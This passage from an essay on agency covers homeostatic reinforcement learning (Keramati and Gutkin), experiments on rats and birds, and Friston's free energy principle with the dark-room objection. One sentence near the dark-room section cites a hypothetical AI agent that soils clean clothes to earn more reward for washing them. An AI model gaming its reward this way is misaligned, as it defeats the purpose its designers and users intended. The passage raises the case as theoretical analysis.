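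Palan and colleagues used a restriction of this kind to learn a control rule from a few examples of an expert's steering. In one test, with four state variables and two controls, they produced the examples by adding random errors to an optimal rule. Ordinary curve-fitting sometimes gave a rule that let the deviations grow without limit. This never happened when they accepted only rules that were optimal for some cost without a cross term. The restriction helped because it ruled out many bad rules, but in this test they also knew that the expert's underlying rule satisfied it. It would have ruled out the correct rule if the expert had corrected 1.5 times the deviation.

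We cannot tell from behaviour alone which restriction to use. Abel and colleagues mention several candidates, including a preference for simple rewards and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether it is useful to describe a system as having goals. They conclude that the choice is arbitrary, and that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. When a mouse runs towards some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and each description implies different behaviour in other situations.

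"Arbitrary" seems too strong, because those differences are often testable. We can swap the cheese, feed the mouse first or foul the rudder, and some descriptions will then predict the behaviour better than others. If two descriptions predict the same result in every test anyone could carry out, Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we have no reason, based on behaviour, to prefer one.

The regulator is a counterexample to the claim that deviation-minimising agents are never expected-utility maximisers, since an agent following the 0.618 rule is both. The claim that they always are is true only in the sense that makes rocks maximisers too. If only a restricted family of utility functions is allowed, some of these agents are maximisers and others are not. The overshooting autopilot maximises no utility function in the natural family because it wastes effort, and the animal torn between food and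 warmth has no utility function at all. Two autopilots that follow the 0.618 rule can also differ in kind, if one stores the number and the other recalculates it when the rudder changes. A third might find the new number by trial and error, treating each step's cost as a negative reward.

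## The homeostatic reinforcement learner: reward as return to a setpoint

Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that neuroscientists also use to model the brain, studies agents that learn by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. It tries to get the largest possible sum of rewards, in which a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each later step's reward once more:

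r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The agent keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each state. After acting, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it has reached. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine signal the difference between this sum and the old estimate. The rule corrects a fault in Hull's model, in which a rat could prefer a lever that delivered food half the time over one that always did, because it had pressed the first more often. If a pellet is worth 27 and no further reward follows, the learner's estimate approaches 27 for a lever that always delivers a pellet and hovers around 13.5 for one that delivers it half the time, however often it presses each.

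Reinforcement learning theory doesn't explain where rewards come from. In a game, for example, a programmer decides that winning is worth 1. Theories of homeostasis explain why a hungry animal should eat, but not how it learns to find food. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin combined the two approaches by following Hull and defining reward as a reduction in drive. They developed and simulated the model in a longer paper, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

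### Reward as a fall in drive

The agent's internal state, H, is a list of quantities such as blood glucose and body temperature, and each has a setpoint, h*. Drive is a single number that grows as the quantities move away from their setpoints:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the agent has one need, with a setpoint of 10 and a present state of 4, and n is twice m, so the drive is the squared deviation, which is 36. A portion of 3 brings the state to 7 and the drive to 9, so the reward is 27. A portion of 6 brings the state to the setpoint, and the reward is 36. A portion of 9 overshoots to 13, where the drive is 9 again, so the reward falls back to 27.

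In this case the reward equals 2K times the deviation, minus K². The first term multiplies need by portion size, much as Hull's last equation multiplied drive by incentive. The second term makes very large portions worse than moderate ones. Some earlier models included only this kind of product of need and portion size, so a bigger portion was always better. Keramati and Gutkin suggest testing the two kinds of model by giving slightly deprived animals portions large enough to overshoot the setpoint.

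The agent is also risk-averse. A certain portion of 3 gives a reward of 27, while an even chance of 0 or 6 gives a reward of 0 or 36, which averages 18, even though the average portion is the same. In a simulation, an agent learned to prefer the compartment with the steadier energy supply over another that supplied the same amount on average, because rare large deviations add more to the drive than frequent small ones.

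This result depends on the exponents. If n equals m, the drive for a single need is the plain distance from the setpoint. Portions of 3 and 6 then earn rewards of 3 and 6, so the agent is indifferent between the sure portion and the gamble. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n > m. They also require m > 1, so that needs compete. With n = 4 and m = 2, the hungry agent still earns 27 for a portion of 3 if it isn't thirsty, but only 13.8 if it is also 6 units short of water. Animals show this kind of interference; for example, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

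*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes the agent's attitude to risk as compatible with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people treat gains and losses. This is right about the weight the agent gives to losses, but not about how it gambles over them. Starting from 4, gaining two units gives the agent a reward of 20, while losing two gives it −28, so losses weigh more than gains, as they do for people. But the agent prefers a sure loss of two units, with a reward of −28, to an even chance of losing four or nothing, with an average reward of −32. Kahneman and Tversky found that people facing losses more often gamble. The 2014 paper lists this pattern among those its drive function doesn't capture.

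A single drive function gives the agent a common scale for comparing its needs, which the animal choosing between food and warmth lacked, but someone still has to decide how much weight each need gets.

### Why the agent returns to its setpoint

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent which maximises discounted reward, defined in this way, also minimises its discounted deviations. Call the drive at the start D₀, the drive after the first step D₁, and so on. The discounted reward is

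(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, first with a minus sign and then, one step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the pairs gives

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last bracket is the discounted sum of the agent's deviations, measured as drive. The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so maximizing the reward minimizes this sum. The 2014 proof assumes that the agent ends at its setpoint, but the result also holds if the agent continues forever with bounded drive. The equation holds for every path, so it also holds for averages over paths and covers an agent that is uncertain about the outcomes of its actions.

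Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bracket drops out. The rewards cancel, and only the first and last drives count. Here are three ways for the agent to get from 4 to 10 in three steps:

| States after each step | Rewards | Total without discounting | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 36, 0, 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 4, 4, 10 | 0, 0, 36 | 36 | 29.16 |
| 0, 4, 10 | −64, 64, 36 | 36 | 22.76 |

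The third agent starves itself down to 0 before it recovers. Without discounting, its later gains fully offset this loss, and it scores as well as the agent that eats at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, starving subtracts 64 from its score now, and undoing that loss later adds back only 57.6.

Keramati and Gutkin offered this as a reason why animals discount the future. One referee, whose report was published with the paper, objected that discounting here solves a problem that only the model creates. The objection seems correct, because if the reward at each step were minus the drive, the agent would avoid the detour with or without discounting, just as the autopilot did when it minimised an undiscounted total. The referee thought it more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible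 explanation.

Defining reward as a change still has a practical advantage. We can split each reward into two parts:

Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁

Over an infinite lifetime, the discounted sum of the first part is D₀ whatever the agent does, so only the second part, a small penalty for being away from the setpoint, affects which behaviour is best. AI researchers deliberately add terms like the first part, a technique called reward shaping, because they can speed up learning without changing what the agent should learn. Yoshida and colleagues point out this connection. With the first part included, a hungry agent gets a large reward as soon as it eats, whereas an agent that received only the penalty would have to notice that its penalties had become smaller.

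The 2014 paper extends its results to any form of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t). Under any of these forms, a pointless detour lowers the agent's total discounted reward. But the exact equivalence holds only with a constant discount factor. In general, the agent minimises the sum of deviations, each weighted by the drop in the discount weight from one step to the next. With a constant factor, those drops shrink at the same rate as the weights themselves. Hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 have drops of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, so the agent gives later deviations relatively less weight than its discounting would suggest.

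One referee pointed out that the proof's result follows from defining drive as distance from the setpoint, so only experiments can show whether real animals' rewards are falls in drive. Another asked how an animal could learn that a body temperature of 45°C is bad if reaching it is fatal. Keramati and Gutkin answered with a simulation in which agents began 30 units from the setpoint, knew nothing and moved one unit at a time. Long runs in the wrong direction were unlikely, and each step that raised the drive made the agent less likely to repeat that step. One agent never went beyond 40 units in a million steps. But among 100,000 agents followed for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units, so at least one would have died while learning if a deviation of 45 units were fatal.

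### Shivering before the cold

Hull's theory has trouble explaining why animals act before they need anything. In an experiment published in 1980, J. G. Mansfield and C. L. Cunningham injected rats with alcohol every day after a distinctive signal. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and the rats cooled markedly on the first day, but the cooling gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves when they noticed the signal.

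In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation of this experiment, the agent can respond to the signal by warming itself or by doing nothing, and the alcohol arrives an hour later either way. Warming raises the drive at first, which is a small punishment, but it prevents a larger deviation from the setpoint later. The agent learns to warm itself at the signal, so it overheats when the alcohol does not arrive.

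The 2011 paper works out how much preparation is best when a signal predicts cold. Suppose the cold will lower body temperature by two degrees for one step. An animal that waits will be two degrees too cold, while one that first shivers until it is a degree too warm will then be only one degree too cold. The squared deviations add up to 4 if the animal waits and 1 + 1 = 2 if it shivers. If the discount factor is close to 1, the best plan is to offset about half of the expected drop in advance. With a factor of 0.9, the best amount is slightly less, about 0.95 degrees, because the later deviation counts for less. With no discounting (a factor of 1), every amount of shivering earns zero total reward, so the agent has no reason to prepare. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that a drug which changes how steeply animals discount should also change how readily they prepare.

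An ordinary thermostat can't prepare in this way. The behaviour also conflicts with the uneasiness account, read literally, because the agent is comfortable when it starts to shiver and shivering makes it less comfortable. Locke would have to say that the signal itself makes the agent uneasy, as he said thinking about a distant good can. In the learner, an estimate of value prompts the shivering, and the model doesn't require the agent to feel anything.

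Yoshida and colleagues describe a related case, in which one deviation has to grow before another can shrink. During an infection, body temperature rises and helps the immune system recover. An agent that considers only the next step would fight the fever, but one that minimises its deviations over time may allow it if the infection would otherwise last long enough. Unlike the detour from 4 to 0, this detour reduces the total deviation.

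### Taste as an estimate of food

The basic definition of reward doesn't explain how food reinforces behavior. Food lowers the drive only after digestion, perhaps hours later, which is too late to reinforce the action that obtained it, whereas dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately. The definition also wrongly predicts that food injected into a vein is rewarding and that saccharin, which doesn't nourish, isn't. Keramati and Gutkin address these problems by assuming that the animal uses taste, smell and other sensations to estimate how food will change its internal state, and that the brain calculates the reward from this estimate. The internal state then changes by the true amount.

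They tested the assumption against D. McFarland's 1969 study of drinking. Thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouths of one group and directly into the stomachs of the other. The first group switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then slowed as their thirst went away. The second group never switched. Yet when McFarland divided the water between the two routes in different proportions, the birds stopped after the same total amount.

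If our agent is at 4 and drinks three units of water, it estimates three units and gets a reward of 27. If the water comes by tube instead, it estimates zero units and gets no reward, though its state still rises to 7. If half comes by each route, it estimates 1.5 units and gets a reward of 15.75, so it responds more slowly than an agent that drinks all its water, but both stop at the same point. The combined model explains both why the birds' pecking rose, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and why it fell, as ordinary homeostasis does.

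The assumption is too strong if it means that food delivered by tube is never rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin cite Miller and Kessen's experiment in support, but the rats in it did learn when the reward was milk delivered by tube. Yoshida and colleagues also point to a 2022 study by Grove and colleagues, in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. Animals must have some way to learn from what happens after swallowing. The natural fix is to let the estimate change with experience, which Yoshida and colleagues allow for.

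But the repair makes saccharin harder to explain. In the model, saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness makes the animal overestimate the nourishment. If experience corrects the estimate, the reward should fade, but rats' preference for saccharin lasted. A fixed, inborn estimate would account for the lasting preference, but then it is odd that Beeler's rodents would not keep working harder for sweetness without calories. A partly inborn estimate that experience changes slowly might fit both results. To test this, we would need to know the estimate's rate of change before looking at what the animals prefer.

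To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, to the reward for very tasty food, regardless of need. If drive is the squared deviation from the setpoint and each portion has size K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/2K. An agent with a setpoint of 10 that eats one unit at a time normally stops at 10, but with a bonus of 4 it stops at 12. If each portion contains three units, the same bonus raises the setpoint by only two thirds of a unit. The apparent setpoint therefore depends on the food on offer. The agent still maximises reward, but the proof no longer applies to its deviations from the true setpoint.

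Learning solves two of the problems that damaged Hull's theory. It explains preparation, and it explains why a light that predicts food becomes attractive without reducing any drive, because the agent learns to assign some of the food's value to the light. The theory still needs the assumption about taste to explain the results with tube feeding and saccharin, and the bonus to explain overeating. Keramati and Gutkin say they don't yet know how to extend it to rewards with no matching bodily variable, such as novelty and company, so it doesn't explain why Harlow's monkeys solved puzzles without a reward.

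### A lever that tasted of the Dead Sea

The hardest test comes from Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They taught 12 rats that when a certain metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, they would get a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. The water came through a tube into the mouth, so the rats couldn't refuse it. They learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, which they liked, and a third by nothing.

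After at least 50 of these pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium shortage. Laboratory rats normally never run short of sodium, so the state was new to them. The next day the salt lever came out without any salt. The rats went to it on its first appearance, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before. When their sodium returned to normal, they partly lost interest in the salt lever again, even though they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

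The definition of reward gets this right. If the sodium setpoint is 10 and the squirt adds 6, its reward is −36 for a rat at its setpoint and +36 for a rat at 4. But many reinforcement learners would still fail. A "model-free" learner stores the value of each cue but not what the cue predicted, so it would go on treating the lever as bad until it had tasted salt in the new state. If it keeps separate values for each combination of internal and external state, it has no value for "short of sodium, salt lever present", because it has never been in that state, and so no reason to rush to the lever.

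In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin proposed a short cut for adjusting stored values, multiplying them all by the ratio of the present drive to the drive during learning. This resembles Hull's general energising drive, and it explains why a hungry animal may do everything more vigorously. It can't explain the salt lever, since multiplying a negative value by a positive number leaves it negative. The main rival model, which Zhang, Berridge and colleagues presented in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), combines what the animal has learned about a cue with a factor for its present state. Robinson and Berridge's version for the lever adds the logarithm of this factor to the learned value, so a large enough factor can turn a bad cue into a good one. But the modeller has to choose the factor and apply it to salt and not to sugar, whereas in the homeostatic model the sign of the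 reward follows from the sodium level.

A "model-based" learner remembers what each cue predicts and works out the value when needed. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats must have done something like this, because they needed to know that this lever meant salt in particular. A homeostatic agent that predicts the salt and then calculates the fall in drive would approach the lever the first time. Keramati and Gutkin had already suggested, based on earlier experiments, that responses to cues work this way. The rats must also know, without having learned it, that a salty taste means sodium and that they lack sodium. This knowledge is presumably inborn, which the assumption about taste allows.

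Rats' foresight seems limited to responses that a cue triggers directly. In earlier studies that Robinson and Berridge mention, sodium-deprived rats did not repeat an action that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. A dozen rats is also a small sample, but brain recordings are consistent with the finding. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the taste of salt reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons when their sodium was normal. When they were short of sodium, salt produced larger peaks than sugar did.

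Robinson and Berridge take the nibbling as evidence that the lever had become attractive in itself, not just as a sign of possible relief. More than 80 per cent of the rats also moved as rats do when they taste something pleasant, such as by sticking out their tongues. This counts against the idea that need works only by making an animal miserable. The homeostatic model is compatible with either view, because it defines reward by the distance between two states, whether the agent experiences the change as pleasure or as the end of discomfort.

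### Bodies that drift and needs that others share

In the original model, nothing happens to the internal state unless something acts on it, so an agent that reaches its setpoint can stop for good. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, gave the agent a body that uses up its supplies and gets tired. They also made time continuous. In the earlier version, the discount factor counted actions, so an action that took a second and one that took an hour each delayed later rewards by one step. In the new version, the reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive is falling, and the equivalence becomes

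V = d + ln(γ) × J

Here V is the discounted reward, d is the present drive and J is the discounted total of future drive. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so V is again largest when J is smallest.

The experiment tested this approach in a simulated room with resources at fixed places. The agent could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep, but at first it didn't know where the resources were or how its body worked. It learned to expect less future deviation from its setpoint at places close to a resource it lacked. This shows that the approach can work, but the experiment didn't compare the agent with any other, and the simulation left out chance events.

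A drive can also include another agent's needs. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents, only one of which had access to food. Each had either high or low energy, and high energy fell to low with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent with the food could eat it or pass it to its partner, and the run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row. When the agent with the food cared only about its own energy, it hardly ever passed the food. Letting it observe its partner's energy made little difference. It did share when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own.

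An agent rewarded for reducing its drive can let its partner starve even when that ends the run for both. Under the equation for discounted reward, a run that stops with no further rewards gives the same total as one in which the agent stays forever at its final drive. An agent that is well fed when the run stops therefore loses no reward. Rewarding drive reduction gives an agent no separate reason to survive unless a designer adds a penalty for dying.

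In a harder version, the agent had to carry food along a row of five positions and judge its partner's energy from an outward expression. It learned to read expressions by practising on its own. Runs lasted about 350 steps when the agent only read its partner's state, about 2,150 when it shared the partner's drive, and between 2,600 and 2,800 when it did both. Yoshida and Man describe the sharing as emergent. The agent did discover how to help, but it had a reason to help only because they had included its partner's deviation in the quantity it was minimising.

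### A utility for states of the body

No fixed set of utilities for portions of food fits this agent's choices. At a state of 4, it prefers a portion of 6 to a portion of 9, because the rewards are 36 and 27. At a state of 1, the rewards are 72 and 81, so the preference reverses. The conflict disappears if we include the internal state in the outcome. The utility of a sequence of internal states is then minus the discounted sum of their drives, and an agent that has finished learning picks the option with the highest expected utility. Its choices therefore satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence.

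This redescription is more defensible than the drunkard's, because an experimenter can measure glucose or sodium before seeing what the animal chooses. If the experimenter also fixes the setpoint and the shape of the drive in advance, the utility function yields predictions that could fail. For example, an animal that must both gain and lose three units should take the gain first. Starting from 4 with a discount factor of 0.9, that order gives a total discounted reward of 2.7, while the reverse gives −4.5. The bonus for tasty food makes the theory harder to test, since a large enough bonus could explain almost any meal. An agent with the bonus still maximises expected utility, but it no longer only minimises deviations from the setpoint.

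How the agent learns determines whether anything inside it compares expected values. A model-based learner predicts what each option will do to its body and calculates how much that will reduce its drive. A model-free learner repeats whichever action has the highest stored value, and will misjudge a new need. The salt experiment suggests that rats have at least some model-based ability, and the persistence of overtrained habits suggests that they also use model-free learning.

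The agent's goal can be satisfied. Once the agent reaches the setpoint, consuming another portion produces a negative reward, and if its state didn't drift, it would have no further reason to act. A living body's state always drifts, so the agent can rest only for a while, as Locke expected of people.

The agent also has a fixed final objective, to minimize the discounted sum of its deviations from its setpoints. It can learn new ways to pursue this objective and come to value new cues, but it can't change its setpoints or the shape of its drive function. Keramati and Gutkin note that in evolution, stability is a means to reproduction, and that animals sometimes sacrifice it for their young. They also suggest that evolution fixed the drive function by determining which internal states a species usually occupies, so a high drive corresponds to a state that is improbable and, in that sense,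 surprising.

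## The agent in the dark room: action as the avoidance of surprise

If a high drive marks an improbable state of the body, a theorist could leave out the drive and start from the probabilities, as the British neuroscientist Karl Friston does in his free energy principle. Organisms keep returning to a limited set of states, and they die when they stop. A human body could have almost any temperature, but nearly every living one is within a degree or two of 37°C. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a state or observation, so improbable states have high surprise. We can therefore describe an organism that stays alive as one that keeps its surprise low. The principle is meant to be very general, and *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* applies it to everything from thermostats and viruses to human civilisations.

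### From a bell curve to a setpoint

Suppose a healthy person's temperature follows a bell curve with its centre, s, at 37°C and a standard deviation, σ, of half a degree. Taking the negative logarithm of the curve gives

surprise = (x − s)²/(2σ²) + a constant

where x is the present temperature. A temperature of 38°C adds 2 to the lowest possible surprise, 39°C adds 8 and 40°C adds 18. Avoiding surprise is then the same as reducing a squared deviation, which is one form of Keramati and Gutkin's drive, and the setpoint is the most probable value.

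The width of the curve determines how much a deviation matters. If skin temperature has a standard deviation of two degrees, a one-degree deviation adds only 0.125 to surprise, a sixteenth of what it adds for core temperature. The surprises of independent variables add up, so the widths of the curves determine how much a deviation in one need counts relative to a deviation in another.

This account works only if the probabilities describe a healthy animal of the species. An animal that has starved for a month has mostly experienced low blood sugar, so a good meal would surprise it if its probabilities came from that experience. Friston assumes that evolution supplies many of an animal's expectations and that learning adjusts others.

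### The bound that the agent can compute

An animal has to infer its temperature from nerve signals, and a signal can have many causes. To find out how surprising a signal is, the animal would have to add up the signal's probability under every possible cause, which is usually impractical. Free energy is a substitute that it can calculate:

free energy = surprise + KL divergence

The KL divergence here measures how far the animal's belief about the cause is from the correct belief given its model and the signal. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

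Say an animal's model gives a 10 per cent chance that its body is cold and a 90 per cent chance that it is warm. Its cold-sensitive nerves fire 80 per cent of the time when it is cold and 20 per cent when it is warm. They are now firing. The joint probability of being cold and getting the signal is 0.08, and for being warm it is 0.18. If the animal considers the two causes equally likely, its free energy is

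0.5 × ln(0.5/0.08) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.18) = 1.43

The signal has a total probability of 0.26, so its surprise is 1.35. If the animal changes its belief to the correct one, a 31 per cent chance of being cold, its free energy also falls to 1.35. To lower it further than perception can, the animal has to act, for example by moving into the sun until the nerves stop firing, which brings the surprise down to 0.30.

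The term "free energy" comes from physics by way of machine learning. In thermodynamics, it is the part of a system's energy that can do work. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, trace the statistical version to a 1995 neural network that inferred the causes of its inputs. They stress that the two quantities are similar in form but not the same, so an animal doesn't lower its free energy in Friston's sense by burning calories.

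### The dark room

An agent that only avoids surprise should apparently shut itself in a dark, silent room, where nothing unpredictable happens. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist (Karl Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark).

Friston replies that a dark room is unsurprising only to a creature that expects one. Suppose a street presents ten equally common scenes, and an agent's model gives each of them a probability of 9.5 per cent and darkness 5 per cent. The agent's surprise is 2.4 in the street and 3.0 in the dark, so it leaves the room, even though nothing there ever changes. Friston points out that some animals do live in dark caves. If such an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 95 per cent, its surprise in the dark is only 0.05, so it stays.

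The weakness of this reply is that a varied environment divides its probability among many scenes. If the agent expects darkness 10 per cent of the time and each of ten street scenes 9 per cent of the time, the dark room is slightly less surprising than any scene in the street. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, mostly in dark and quiet rooms, so this simple calculation implies that they would minimise surprise by staying in bed. To avoid that result, the model has to predict sequences, such as light following ten hours of darkness. Friston does say that an agent's model must include wandering from state to state.

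Thornton had a different worry, that the theory is true by definition if the agent can have any model, and predicts stupid behaviour if the agent has no substantial model. Thornton imagines four robots that film football matches and avoid surprise, each with its own way of assigning probabilities. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline, and another does nothing because it expects blobs. The third wanders off and ends up looking at a tartan flag, whose texture fits its assumptions. The fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees.

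Friston answers that only one possible robot has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. But a robot that expected a blank wall and pointed its camera at one would have less surprise than any robot that filmed the match. A broadcaster would scrap it for producing no useful pictures, a standard that is independent of the robot's surprise. Clark similarly says that nothing in the theory fixes which job we should judge the robots on, or what period we should average over. Friston's answer is that the job is to keep free energy low over time, "nothing more, and nothing less". He also accepts that his argument contains a deliberate tautology, like the one in natural selection: dark-room agents can exist only if they can survive in dark rooms.

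*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the problem to AI agents that maximise reward. An agent trained with rewards for cleaning dirty clothes might soil clean ones to wash them again. The homeostatic learner would gain nothing by doing this if its deviation were the amount of dirt, just as it gained nothing by starving itself before eating.

### Can the theory explain anything at all?

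Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, directed the objection at predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain's main task is to reduce errors in its predictions. They first reject the obvious answer that hunger would drive the agent out. Colin Klein had pointed out in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018) that someone lying in the dark can easily predict hunger: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." An agent can make this prediction without being moved to act on it.

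Sun and Firestone grant that an agent will leave a dark room if it predicts that it doesn't linger in dark rooms, but they object that this kind of answer is too easy. By the same reasoning, people dance because they predict that they won't keep still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had the same problem when he explained talking to oneself as "self-reinforcing". Noam Chomsky objected that reinforcement explains nothing if anyone can postulate it for any act. The drives that Hull's defenders invented to explain monkeys' curiosity had the same fault.

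The objection is much stronger for charity than for body temperature. A physiologist can measure the temperatures of healthy people, fit a curve to them and then predict when someone will put on a coat, and that prediction could fail. Nobody has a comparable way to measure an expectation of giving to charity before seeing who gives.

Two replies appeared the same year. In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that agents make optimistic predictions, such as that their blood sugar will be adequate even during a famine, and then act to make them true. They also claim that the theory is highly testable, because once we specify the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything else has to follow from reducing prediction error in the long run. That is a fair standard, but it doesn't answer Sun and Firestone's complaint, which was about where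 the initial expectations come from.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), use curiosity instead to explain why the agent leaves the room. An agent that wants few surprises in the future should learn about the world now, even if its surprise rises for a while. This argument depends on the formula for choosing plans, which researchers write in several ways. Seth and colleagues doubt that the free energy principle will explain the details of reading poetry or riding rollercoasters, but they don't count this as a failure, because they see the principle as a framework for generating testable models and not as a testable hypothesis itself.

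In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone responded to both the optimism and curiosity explanations. They imagined a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip that supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat that keeps the right temperature. An agent that was optimistic only about its body would stay there forever, but most people would eventually leave. If the agent's optimism also covers friends and mountain walks, we need to know its desires to say what counts as optimistic, since an ascetic would be optimistic about a day alone. Curiosity doesn't explain every case either. A dying person may take a long-planned trip that can improve few future predictions, and people reread poems they know by heart.

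Some defenders of the principle also dislike the appeal to optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* treats it as wishful thinking, and points out that by the same logic an agent that expected to sit in the dark would also be an optimist. The main criticism of the principle, according to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), is still its generality. The paper describes active inference, the more specific theory of how agents perceive and act, as falsifiable, and mentions recent attempts to distinguish it from rival theories.

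### Are desires a kind of prediction?

We usually explain why someone drinks water by her desire to quench her thirst and her belief that water will quench it. Clark proposes that a single kind of state can play both roles. On his view, wanting a glass of water is predicting that one is drinking it, and drinking removes the resulting prediction error. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite his *Beyond Desire?* (2020) for the view that goals and predictions are not essentially different.

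However, the agent could also remove the error by no longer predicting the drink, which is often easier than finding water. One solution is to make some predictions immune to evidence. But people on hunger strike or a religious fast do revise their predictions about eating and drinking, as Klein argues. A prediction with an exception for every such case would only describe what people do.

Van de Cruys and colleagues prefer to treat the difference between beliefs and goals as a matter of degree. Each prediction has a precision, which is the confidence the agent gives it. The more precise a prediction is, the less evidence changes it and the more it works like a goal. A hunger striker temporarily gives her political commitments more precision than her expectation of being fed. When a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics finds that she isn't, she lowers the expectation, and something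 like a goal turns into something like a belief. This is an attraction of the theory, because people do seem to acquire and lose aims gradually, partly by learning what they can achieve.

But precision affects both what an agent believes and how strongly it acts, and these two roles can conflict. Suppose an agent expects to be at 37°C and its senses report 35°C. If it gives the expectation nine times the weight of the evidence, it will believe that it is at 36.8°C and act to remove the 1.8-degree error between that belief and its senses. With the weights reversed, it will believe that it is at 35.2°C and have only 0.2 degrees of error to correct. So the more strongly an agent acts to get warm, the more it underestimates how cold it is, and the worse it will judge how much firewood to collect. A designer can avoid this by separating the agent's estimate of its present temperature from its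 expectation about its future temperature. The agent then has one state that follows the facts and another that it acts to fulfil, and these closely resemble a belief and a desire.

Sun and Firestone's best example is someone much like Locke's drunkard. On his way out for the evening, he predicts that he will drink too much, so he carries less cash and asks his friends to watch him. If agents act to fulfil their predictions, he should drink all the more, and his friends, who now predict the same thing, should encourage him. A defender can answer that only some predictions produce movement. Van de Cruys and colleagues say these are precise predictions about the position of one's own body. Muscles may well work this way, but that doesn't explain why the drinker's brain should turn "I will refuse the third glass" into movement and not "I will accept it", and the obvious explanation is that he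 wants to stay sober.

The language of the theory's supporters sometimes gives the same impression. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* lists an aversion to low blood sugar among an agent's "prior beliefs". *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* distinguishes agents with built-in preferences from agents without them. Both end up with a good model of their surroundings by minimising free energy, but the preferences also lead an agent to seek out the states it prefers, which gets it out of the dark room.

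We can also translate any set of desires into expectations. An agent that minimises its average surprise maximises expected utility, with the logarithm of each outcome's probability as its utility. Conversely, if someone values tea two units more than coffee, we make tea e², or about 7.4, times as probable in the model, and an agent that avoids surprise will choose tea. This works for any finite list of outcomes with finite utilities, so calling desires expectations doesn't rule any of them out and mostly just renames them. The part of the theory that might explain desire is its account of how precisions change.

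*Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) similarly argues that the principle could unify a good deal of science but leaves important parts of behaviour unexplained. Klein also raises a practical objection in *Predictive Processing* (2020). He argues that a brain which passes on only its errors may need many rounds of guessing to reach an answer, which is too slow when a lion is approaching. He accepts that error signals work well in more limited roles, such as controlling movement.

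### Does it follow from physics?

Friston's other reason for describing agents in terms of expectation is that he thinks physics requires it. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask "if things exist, what must they do?", whereas many biological theories start from what things must do in order to exist. They call the free energy principle "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in mechanics, which helps to calculate where a particular ball will go but doesn't explain how to throw one.

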